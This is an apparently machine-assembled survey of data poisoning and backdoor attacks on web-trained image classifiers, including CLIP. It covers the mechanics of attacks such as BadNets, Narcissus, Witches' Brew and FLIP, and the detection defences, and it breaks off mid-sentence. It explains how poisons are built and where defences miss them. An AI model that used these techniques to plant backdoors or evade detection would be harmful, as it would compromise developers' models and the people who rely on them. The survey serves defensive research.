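# Detecting Data Poisoning and Backdoors in Image Classifiers Trained on Web Data

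## How web images become a classifier, and what an attacker can change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "stop sign" or "otter". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers supply many example pictures with labels or captions instead of writing rules to tell categories apart, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of these examples so that the trained network makes the errors the attacker wants. If the errors appear only when a picture contains a certain mark or pattern, the network has a backdoor, and that mark or pattern is its trigger.

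Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues observed in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, while people who build datasets often let them in by collecting material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web.

### Where the pictures and labels come from

ImageNet is the best-known collection of labelled photographs, and its most used version holds about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet's builders took the category names from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and searched for photographs of each category on Flickr and other search engines. The category searched for became the proposed label for every picture returned. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace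 for small paid tasks, then looked at a grid of the pictures returned for a category such as "whippet" and selected those that contained one. A picture stayed if a convincing majority selected it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose between labels and did not know the other categories. More than a fifth of the images the researchers examined showed objects from several categories, and they judged this kind of check unlikely to correct the search engine's errors. It offers even less protection against an attacker, because a worker who has to decide only whether a picture contains an otter will pass any doctored picture that still shows one.

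Larger collections don't use workers at all. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues built the dataset described in *LAION-5B* (2022) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted images that came with alt-text, the description a page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. An existing model scored how well each text fitted its image, and the team dropped the pairs with low scores, cutting about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion. They released a list of image addresses with captions and a few scores, so anyone who trains on it must download the pictures from whoever controls those addresses at the time. The LAION organisation later released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists of known illegal images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption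 19M)* (2025). This kind of matching finds only material that somebody has already listed, so it would miss newly poisoned images.

Developers also combine data from many contributors or build on public datasets. For example, a face recognition company may train on photographs that its users upload, so each user controls only a small part of the data. Much of the research in this field uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. Those pictures come from a mass download of search engine results, though the dataset's makers labelled them afresh.

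### Training with labels and with captions

In ordinary supervised training each example is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an image and a label. The network F has adjustable parameters θ, and training looks for the values that minimise the average loss over all N examples:

θ* = arg min (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

The loss L is large when the network gives a low probability to the label in the data. The formula is the same regardless of who supplied an example or whether its label is correct.

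CLIP, a method from OpenAI, replaces the labels with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries. They then trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of B pairs, which gives B² combinations of an image and a text, of which only B are real pairs. Training pushes the vectors of the real pairs towards the same direction and those of the other B² − B combinations apart. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a learned scale factor. The model's probability that image i belongs with text j is then exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). The loss penalises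 low probability on the true match, once for each image across the batch's texts and once for each text across the batch's images.

To turn the result into a classifier, a developer writes a short phrase for every category, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the phrases through the text network. A new picture gets the category whose vector is closest to its own. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard older network, in this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. During training, the caption serves as the label, and whoever wrote the web page wrote the caption. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, stress that no human reviews such data before it reaches the training algorithm, and that automatic cleaning, such as removing duplicates, is meant to reduce noise and was never meant as a security measure.

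### What poisoning is

Suppose an attacker alters M of the N examples in a training set, where M is much smaller than N. *SoK* (2025), a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the poison rate as M/N. Some papers instead give the rate within a single class, which makes the same attack look much larger. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues replaced 10% of one class in a five-class dataset of flower photographs, or about 2% of the whole dataset.

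In untargeted poisoning, also called an availability attack, the attacker wants the classifier to do badly in general. A developer has a fair chance of noticing this because accuracy on ordinary test images drops. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to get particular test images wrong, and picks those images in advance but does not modify them. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage-screening system to pass one specific bag as safe. The system appears to work perfectly until that bag arrives. A backdoor attacker does not need to choose the image beforehand, since the trigger works on many images, but must be able to put the trigger into the picture or onto the object in front of the camera.

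Attackers also differ in what they can change. A dirty-label poison has a wrong label. In a clean-label poison, the attacker alters the image and leaves a label that still looks correct. Other attackers alter only the labels.

### Five attacks and what they leave behind

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the classic backdoor attack, which adds a small visible mark to training pictures and gives them a wrong label. The paper assumes a dishonest contractor who trains the network for a customer, but the backdoor is planted through the training data, and later researchers treat BadNets as a data attack. In a traffic sign dataset, the marks were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%,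 compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, so a test on clean signs would reveal little.

A careful reviewer could spot a BadNets image. The Blended attack is harder to spot because it mixes a pattern into the picture, though the label is still wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, without knowing anything about the network or the other training data. About 50 poisons in a training set of around 600,000 images, a poison rate of roughly 0.008%, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

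Both attacks depend heavily on the wrong label. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A BadNets trigger worked on 88.12% of test images when the poisoned images had wrong labels, but on only 2.60% when the labels were correct, because a network that sees a marked bird labeled "bird" can learn from the bird and ignore the mark. Their own attack, also called Narcissus, overcomes this by making a faint change across images of the target class, which keep their correct labels. Poisoning 25 images this way, or 0.05% of the dataset and 0.5% of the bird class, gave a success rate of 97.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.59% to 95.20%.

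The *Witches' Brew* attack, usually known as gradient matching, is the standard example of clean-label targeted poisoning. Its poisoned pictures are slightly altered but correctly labeled, and they share no trigger. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet's images, changing each pixel by fewer than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. A network trained from scratch on the altered dataset misclassified the unmodified picture they had chosen. Human inspection is a weak safeguard against such changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the altered images that kept their original labels.

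The FLIP attack changes only labels and leaves the images untouched. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) assume the attackers are colluding crowdworkers who can submit only labels. Changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 created a backdoor with a 99.4% success rate and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points. A defender has no altered images to find, but a thousand wrong labels provide much more evidence than 25 faintly altered images.

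Attackers need even fewer poisoned examples when a model is trained on captioned images. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on three million captioned web images. When 300 of the training examples (0.01%) were poisoned, adding a small patch to a test image made the model assign it to the attacker's category about half the time. Attacks on a single chosen image succeeded 40% of the time with only three poisoned examples.

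A threat model describes what the attacker and defender each know and control, and it differs among the attacks above. In most of this research, the attacker controls some of the examples but has no access to the training code or the finished network. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker knows almost nothing, Zeng and colleagues gave the attacker sample pictures from the target class, and Geiping and colleagues assumed at first that the attacker knows the design of the victim's network. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the poison around it. The defender normally sees the whole dataset but does not know the trigger, the target class, M, or whether an attack has taken place. Many defences also use a trusted set, a small collection of examples that someone has verified.

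### How to measure an attack and a defence

Researchers measure an attack with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the trained network's accuracy on unmodified test images, which a competent attacker keeps high. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. To measure it for a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to many test images and count how many receive that label. A targeted attack may concern only one image, so they have to repeat the experiment. Carlini and Terzis, for example, trained 32 models and counted how many gave the wrong answer.

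An attack's success rate does not fall to zero even when a defence works perfectly, because classifiers trained on clean data also make mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained a network on entirely clean labels and found that it still classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of trucks with the trigger as deer. A 6% success rate after a defence would therefore mean that the defence had fully removed the dog-to-cat backdoor, but only partly removed the truck-to-deer one.

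A detector also has a detection rate, which is the share of poisons it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of clean examples it flags. Good values for both do not guarantee a safe classifier. Dey and Islam compared two ways of finding the labels that FLIP had changed. In the attack that turns dogs into cats, the method that was better at ranking poisons above clean examples left the attack succeeding 2.6 times as often after they retrained the network on the remaining data. The amount of data discarded also matters. Han and colleagues report a defence that suppressed backdoors very well but discarded so much data that the final classifier was right less than half the time.

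### When a defender can act

Before training, a defender can look for suspect examples and remove them (data sanitisation). During training, the defender can change the algorithm so that a few odd examples have less influence. After training, the defender can examine the finished network for a backdoor and try to repair it. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it, while those that act beforehand are rare. The stages overlap, though, because many sanitisation methods first train a network on the suspect data, use its feature space (the vectors it computes for images in one of its inner layers) to pick out poisons, and then train a second network on what is left.

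### Why rare poisons are hard to isolate

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are poisons, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It flags 95 of the 100 poisons. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 flagged images, then, 0.94% are poison. In general, for detection rate d, false alarm rate f and poison rate ε, the share of flagged examples that are really poison is

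dε / (dε + f(1 − ε))

At a poison rate of 1%, about 49% of the images the same detector flagged would be poison. To reach even 50% in the original case, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean image in 10,500.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting them removes about 1% of the data, which a developer can usually do without. Reviewing them by hand means checking more than a hundred images for each poison, and the reviewer will probably miss most of the poisons if they are clean-label. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, a 1% false alarm rate would flag nearly 60 million pairs. Five poisons also remain in the million images, and they may be enough to work, since Carlini and Terzis needed only three in three million.

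### Four views of the defence

Researchers disagree about where to focus the defence. Some argue that poisons, however faint, must leave a trace in the data or in the course of training, so the defender should find and remove them. Others prefer to inspect the trained model, since a backdoor must be somewhere in the network to work. A third group distrusts both kinds of detector and wants a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples or sources are altered. A fourth group would act earlier, by controlling who can change a picture or a label between its collection and its use. Many researchers combine these approaches, and a developer can too, for instance by checking where the data came from, filtering it, and testing the finished classifier for triggers.

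## The view that poisoned images can be found as statistical outliers

Suppose an attacker takes photographs of trucks, changes one pixel in each and labels them "deer". If the attack works, the network classifies these pictures as deer even though they show none of a deer's features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that the network must rely on the features of a truck together with the trigger, so its inner-layer activations will differ from those for real deer. (This Chen is not the author of the Blended attack.) Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give a reason to expect a large difference: the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training favours inner layers that amplify it. On this view, a trigger strong enough to change the network's answer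 also sets the poisoned images apart in feature space, and a defender can measure that gap without knowing what the trigger looks like.

The argument is strong but isn't a proof. Training only requires the network to output "deer" for the doctored truck images, and a network that represented them in the middle of the real deer images would do that just as well. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the poisoned images stay separate.

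Detecting the gap between poisoned and clean images seems to require a trained network. Tran and colleagues ran their detector directly on pixels and found the signal too weak. Chen and colleagues sorted poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits with 58.6% accuracy when they clustered raw pixels, compared with 99.97% when they clustered the network's features.

### Distance from the centre of a class

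The simplest filters compute the average vector of each class, μ_y, and delete the images that lie furthest from it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe two versions for a problem with two classes, y and z. The sphere filter deletes an example x labelled y if

‖x − μ_y‖ > r_y

for some radius r_y. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres, and deletes x if

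|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_z⟩| > s_y.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that the sphere filter weights every dimension equally, while the slab filter considers only one direction.

Both filters have an obvious weakness because the poisons help determine where the centre is. Steinhardt and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning of a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, with an attacker who adds 30% poisoned data. They derived an upper bound of 7% on the test error for a filter given the true centres. When the filter computed the centres from the poisoned data, their attack raised the error to 40%. With 5% poisoned data or less, they could still certify that the classifier would remain accurate.

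Distance can also miss a shift in one direction when the feature space has thousands of dimensions, because it adds up the natural variation in all of them. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of poisoned and clean images' feature vectors overlapped substantially, although the two groups separated clearly along one well-chosen direction.

### Deep k-NN

A defender can also compare each image with its neighbours. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed such a filter against clean-label targeted poisoning, and in particular against an attack called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular airplane photograph, x_t, as a frog. The attacker starts from a frog picture x_b and looks for the image x that minimises

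‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where φ gives an image's feature vector and β is a weight. The first term pulls the picture towards the airplane in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the original frog. Training on several such frogs moves the boundary between the classes until the airplane falls on the frog side. To a person the poisons are correctly labelled frogs, but in feature space they sit among airplanes.

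Deep k-NN finds the k training images closest to each image and deletes the image if its label is not the most common one among them. If n poisons surround the airplane, each has at most n − 1 other poisons as neighbours, so a k above 2n keeps the poisons from outnumbering the airplanes among those neighbours. The defender doesn't know n but can overestimate it without much harm. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images in a class, because the method starts to delete clean images when k is much larger.

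In a CIFAR-10 test with 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, the Deep k-NN filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. A filter based on distance from the class centre found 395 poisons. Against the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The centre filter removed 509 poisons and 9.1% of the clean images. In both experiments, the features came from a network trained only on clean data, and a developer who trains from scratch on web images does not have such a network.

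The vote also fails if too few clean images surround the poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger attack of the same family, found that most poisons passed the vote when they outnumbered the images of the target's true class. The defence stopped the attack completely only with k above 150, at which point it removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. Peri and colleagues found that the defence weakened when the target's class was less than 70% as large as the others, and they restored it by duplicating that class's images before the vote.

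### Activation clustering

Backdoor poisons share a trigger, so they may form their own group, which activation clustering tries to find. Chen and colleagues train a network on the suspect data, record the output of its last hidden layer for every training image, and sort these vectors by class. They then reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions, because distances become uninformative when there are too many dimensions. Finally, they split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the cluster with the nearer centre.

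It splits clean classes too, so the defender still has to judge the clusters. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- **Size.** When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller cluster usually held about 15% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, though sometimes as unevenly as 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
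- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender retrains the network without one cluster and lets it classify the missing images. Let l be the number that receive their given label and p the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio l/p below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. Poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones 3.54 or more, so this was the most reliable test, at the price of another training run.

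The clustering was almost perfect when 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned. On traffic signs it made no mistakes at poison rates of 15% and 33% within a class. It also worked on a class that the researchers had deliberately made varied by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. But these are very high poison rates. The team could not plant a backdoor in the traffic sign network with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so we can learn little from these experiments about attacks that need only a few dozen images. Subtle triggers are also harder to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean images and poisons with a single altered pixel do not separate well on CIFAR-10.

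### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also work class by class, but they look for a direction instead of a cluster. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and take a feature vector hᵢ for every image in the class.
2. Centre the vectors by subtracting their mean h̄.
3. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
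4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ⟨hᵢ − h̄, v⟩².
5. Delete the 1.5m images with the highest scores, where m is an upper limit on the number of poisons, and retrain from scratch.

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method deletes images from all of them. With m = 500 on CIFAR-10, it deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, about 15% of the data.

The original experiments added 250 or 500 poisons to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. In most runs the method left fewer than ten poisons, and the retrained network's attack success rate was close to that of a network trained on clean data. In the worst run, with airplanes labelled as birds, the method missed 57 of 250 poisons, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. Tran and colleagues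 also merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" to see whether more natural variation would hide the poisons. The method found every poisoned car labelled as a pet.

### How far apart the poisons must be

Tran and colleagues gave a condition under which this is bound to work. Let ε be the poison rate within the class, Δ the difference between the mean feature vectors of clean and poisoned images, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned images, then the covariance of the whole class is

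Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is extra variance along the line between the two means, and it amounts to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If it is large enough compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance has to lie close to that line. Their lemma requires

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

In that case v captures at least two-thirds of the squared distance between the two means, so they are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of either group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean, so the groups barely overlap.

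The required distance is √(6/ε) times σ. That is about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 245 when 0.01% is poisoned, or 100 images in a class of a million. A second version of the lemma, for a finite set of images, has a constant of 10 instead of 6, which raises these figures to about 14 and 316. This version also requires more images as ε falls.

Tran and colleagues describe the constants as somewhat arbitrary, and the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so rare poisons that fail it may still be detectable. The dependence on ε is harder to avoid. A few poisons add almost nothing to the variance of a large class, so unless the network places them extraordinarily far away, the top direction will reflect some ordinary difference between clean pictures. The network doesn't need to place them that far away, because they only have to fall on the right side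 of a boundary. Deep k-NN, by contrast, works better when poisons are rare, because their neighbours outvote them more easily.

### Too few poisons, and too many

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with trucks labelled as deer and a one-pixel trigger, and reduced the number of poisoned images. They helped activation clustering by specifying which cluster to remove images from. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, including their own, SPECTRE.

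| Poisons added to a class of 5,000 | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, both older methods made the attack more successful than it was with no defence, because they deleted clean deer images and kept the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded in defending against 250 poisoned images, so the result depends a good deal on the classes and the trigger.

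Other attacks were hard to defend against even at higher poisoning rates. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) put 100 clean-label poisons among 800 images and specified which class the detector should search. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of the poisons. In *Just Rotate it* (2022), where the trigger is a rotation, the method removed about 75% of the poisons, and the attack still worked about 42% of the time. Han and colleagues cite a comparison of five such criteria on CIFAR-10 in which none picked out clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Later attackers designed poisons to close the gap between poisoned and clean images in feature space.

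More poisons don't always make detection easier either. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random poison above a random clean image (0.5 is chance). The AUROC for spectral signatures fell from 0.934 at 1% to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. Activation clustering found 91.6% of the poisons at 1% and 96.0% at 5%, but it flagged nothing at 10%, where the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

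Both detectors failed because half of the target class was poisoned. The attacker had given the same label to 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images. Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Spectral signatures score images by their distance from the overall mean. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the clean and poisoned centres, that mean lies ε‖Δ‖ from the clean centre and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. These distances are equal at ε = 0.5, and above 0.5 the clean images are the outliers. A combined score from both detectors did no better, at 0.545.

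### How SPECTRE recovers weak signals

Hayase and colleagues argue that spectral signatures often fail because the method measures images along the wrong direction in feature space. Clean images of deer, for example, vary greatly in some directions and very little in others. If the poisons are displaced by 3 units in a direction where clean deer images have a standard deviation of 0.5, they should be conspicuous. But if the clean images have a standard deviation of 20 in some other direction, the top singular vector will point in that direction instead.

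The remedy is to rescale the space until clean images vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening:

h̃ᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(hᵢ − μ̂)

Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean images. The defender has to estimate them from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. An ordinary covariance would include the variance that the poisons add, so whitening with it would shrink the gap it is supposed to reveal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which stays close to the true values even if an attacker has chosen a small share of the points. With 125 one-pixel poisons, the method caught none without whitening, 51 with an ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust one.

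Two further steps surround the whitening. Before it, SPECTRE reduces the 4,096 dimensions of the features to a smaller number k, because a robust estimate in so many dimensions would need far more images than a class contains. No single k worked for every attack: with k fixed at 20, the method missed every poison in at least one experiment. SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that makes the remaining outliers most pronounced. After whitening, it scores each image by

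τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

and Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data. At α = 0 the score is proportional to squared distance from the centre, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection that Tran and colleagues used. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which emphasises the strongest directions without relying on one. Against 250 poisons divided between two different trigger pixels, this left 30 poisons in the data, compared with 69 for plain distance and 97 for the single direction.

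SPECTRE removed every poison in tests with clean-label backdoors, including cases with only 62 poisons where spectral signatures found none. The theory behind its robust estimator gives less assurance than these results, because it assumes that the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the number of images is at least on the order of k²/ε². For k = 50 and ε = 5%, that is about a million images, ignoring constants, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. The defender also has to guess ε. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets that an algorithm had condensed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked in some cases on one dataset, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another.

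### Does the feature space matter more than the statistic?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE use different statistics, but they all apply them to a network that has already learned from the poisoned data. In 2026, Dey and Islam tested how much this matters by keeping the statistic fixed and changing the feature space. They used FLIP, the attack that alters only labels, to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. Their first statistic, a graded form of the Deep k-NN vote, was the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label from the image.

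For dogs relabelled as cats, this check had an AUROC of 0.546 in the features of the poisoned network, barely better than chance. It reached 0.967 in the features of DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 in those of a network with the same design as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels. A defender could not train that last network, but its result shows that an ordinary classifier's features work very well for this check until the network has fitted the wrong labels.

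The most effective statistic in these tests was similar to the oldest one. It measures how much better an image matches the centre of some other class than the centre of its own, after each centre is recomputed without the 20% of images furthest from it. The next table shows how many clean images each method had to delete to catch 90% of the poisoned images.

| Method | Trucks relabelled as deer | Dogs relabelled as cats |
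|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | 90% not reached |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | 90% not reached |
| Comparison of class centres in DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

SPECTRE did stop the truck attack, reducing its success rate to 0.97% by deleting 10,000 images. The comparison of centres reduced it to 0.20% by deleting 2,981, and the retrained network was more accurate. On dogs and cats, SPECTRE left a success rate of 51.3% and the comparison of centres left 24.3%. SPECTRE loses so many clean images partly because it deletes the same share of every class. When Dey and Islam specified the target class, it found 82.8% of the relabelled dogs while deleting 1,739 clean images, which is roughly competitive.

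The choice of feature space matters more for some statistics than for others. Activation clustering did much worse with DINOv2 features, where its AUROC within the cat class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. The method searches for a second group inside a class, regardless of whether the labels fit the images, and that group exists because the poisoned network has learned the attack. These results suggest that the poisoned network keeps the relabelled dogs apart from real cats, as the original argument predicts, but in a region where their neighbours are also labelled "cat", so a vote among neighbours doesn't expose them. Defenders should therefore check labels using features that were never fitted to those labels, but they need the poisoned network's features to find hidden groups. Label checks will probably also do little against clean-label backdoors such as Narcissus, since a faintly altered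 bird labelled "bird" is likely to remain close to other birds in feature space.

Dey and Islam tested only one dataset, one network design and one trigger that worked. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, where a simple vote among neighbours in its feature space classifies 96.3% of images correctly. The results may not hold for medical scans or satellite pictures, which would need their own tests. Captioned data for CLIP has no fixed classes, so a defender would have no class centres to compare.

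Even in a good feature space, some mislabelled images are not outliers. Dey and Islam found 265 dog images that an attacker could relabel as cats without making them stand out, because at least half of each image's neighbours were already cats. They found no such images for trucks and deer. The audit removed the truck attack completely, but on the three pairs of classes where such images existed, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

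## The view that training behaviour or a few verified images can expose the rest

An outlier filter uses the positions of images in the feature space of a fully trained network. A defender who controls the training can also record how the network learns each image, or change the training so that poisoned images stand out. A defender who has verified even a few images as clean doesn't have to guess what clean data looks like from a mixture of clean and poisoned images.

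Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that filters of the first kind let the network train on the poisoned data and then work only if it happens to separate the poisons from the clean images. In their tests, SPECTRE found at least 77.8% of the poisons from each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, but on a traffic sign dataset it found none of the poisons from four of the nine attacks. The attacker has no influence after handing over the data, so the defender can train on it in any way that might reveal the poisons.

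### Poisons that the network learns first

A trigger gives the network an easy rule, so it may learn poisoned images sooner than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. The loss fell faster on poisoned images in all nine, and in six it was close to zero on those images after two epochs (passes through the data). The more successful the attack, the faster this loss fell. They argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or requires more poisoned images.

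Deleting the images with the lowest loss is not enough. Some poisons keep a high loss, 50 or 100 survivors can be enough for certain attacks, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore works in three steps:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train with the loss sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ, where ℓ is an image's ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. When ℓ drops below γ the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near γ, while many poisons fall through it.
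2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 epochs, lower the loss on the remaining images and raise it on the ones set aside.

The third step can work with a small sample of the poisoned images. If 5,000 of them all link the same trigger to the same class, breaking that link for 500 also weakens it for the rest. The defender has to control the training but needs no clean images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained normally on clean data.

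The method is much less convincing when poisons are rare. The Narcissus attack uses only 25 poisons among 50,000 images, so at least 475 of the 500 images set aside must be clean, and the third step teaches the network to get them wrong. The network may not learn rare poisons quickly either. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Gao, Peng and colleagues found that the loss on Narcissus poisons stayed above the loss on clean images. The loss was also often higher than on clean images for a partial backdoor, whose trigger works only on one class of picture, such as airplanes. Qi and colleagues tried to use the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. In their tests, Dynamic, an attack that varies the trigger from image to image, still succeeded 95.8% of the time after Anti-Backdoor Learning. Li and colleagues had reduced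 the same attack's success rate to 18.5%, but with a different network and a poison rate of 10%.

### Making clean images hard to learn

Confusion training, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, doesn't rely on the speed at which a network learns poisons. It stops the network from learning the clean images:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on batches of suspect images together with batches of trusted images that carry random wrong labels. The combined loss is [ℓ(suspect) + (λ − 1)·ℓ(mislabelled)]/λ, with λ above 2, so the mislabelled images have the greater weight. Their labels change at every step, which prevents the network from memorising them.
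3. Flag each suspect image whose given label the network still predicts.

Training on a trusted photograph of a bird labelled "ship" and then "frog" damages the network's link between birds and the label "bird", but not its link between a yellow square and "speed limit", because no trusted image contains the square. By the end, the network gets most clean images wrong but still predicts the labels attached to the poisoned ones. The defender repeats the procedure for several rounds, dropping the suspect images with the highest loss each time, so poisoned images make up a growing share of those that remain. The defender then flags images only in classes that appear to be under attack.

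With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images in each of 20 combinations of attack and dataset, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.5%. The trusted images need no labels, since the network from the first step can supply them. Cutting the trusted set to 250 images raised the false alarm rate to as much as 21.4%. The method also failed often with two of the four network designs tested.

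Confusion training assumes that the trigger is separate from the features of the class. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *ASSET* that Narcissus blends the two, so training that disrupts the features a network has learned for birds may disrupt the trigger as well. When Gao and colleagues tested confusion training on 25 Narcissus poisons, it found 12% of them. It can do better with more poisons. When Han and colleagues used 500, it reduced the attack success rate from 91.2% to 9.9%.

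ASSET also trains the network to treat poisons differently, but it does so by setting two goals against each other. Let B be a trusted set, D the suspect data and L a loss. ASSET looks for

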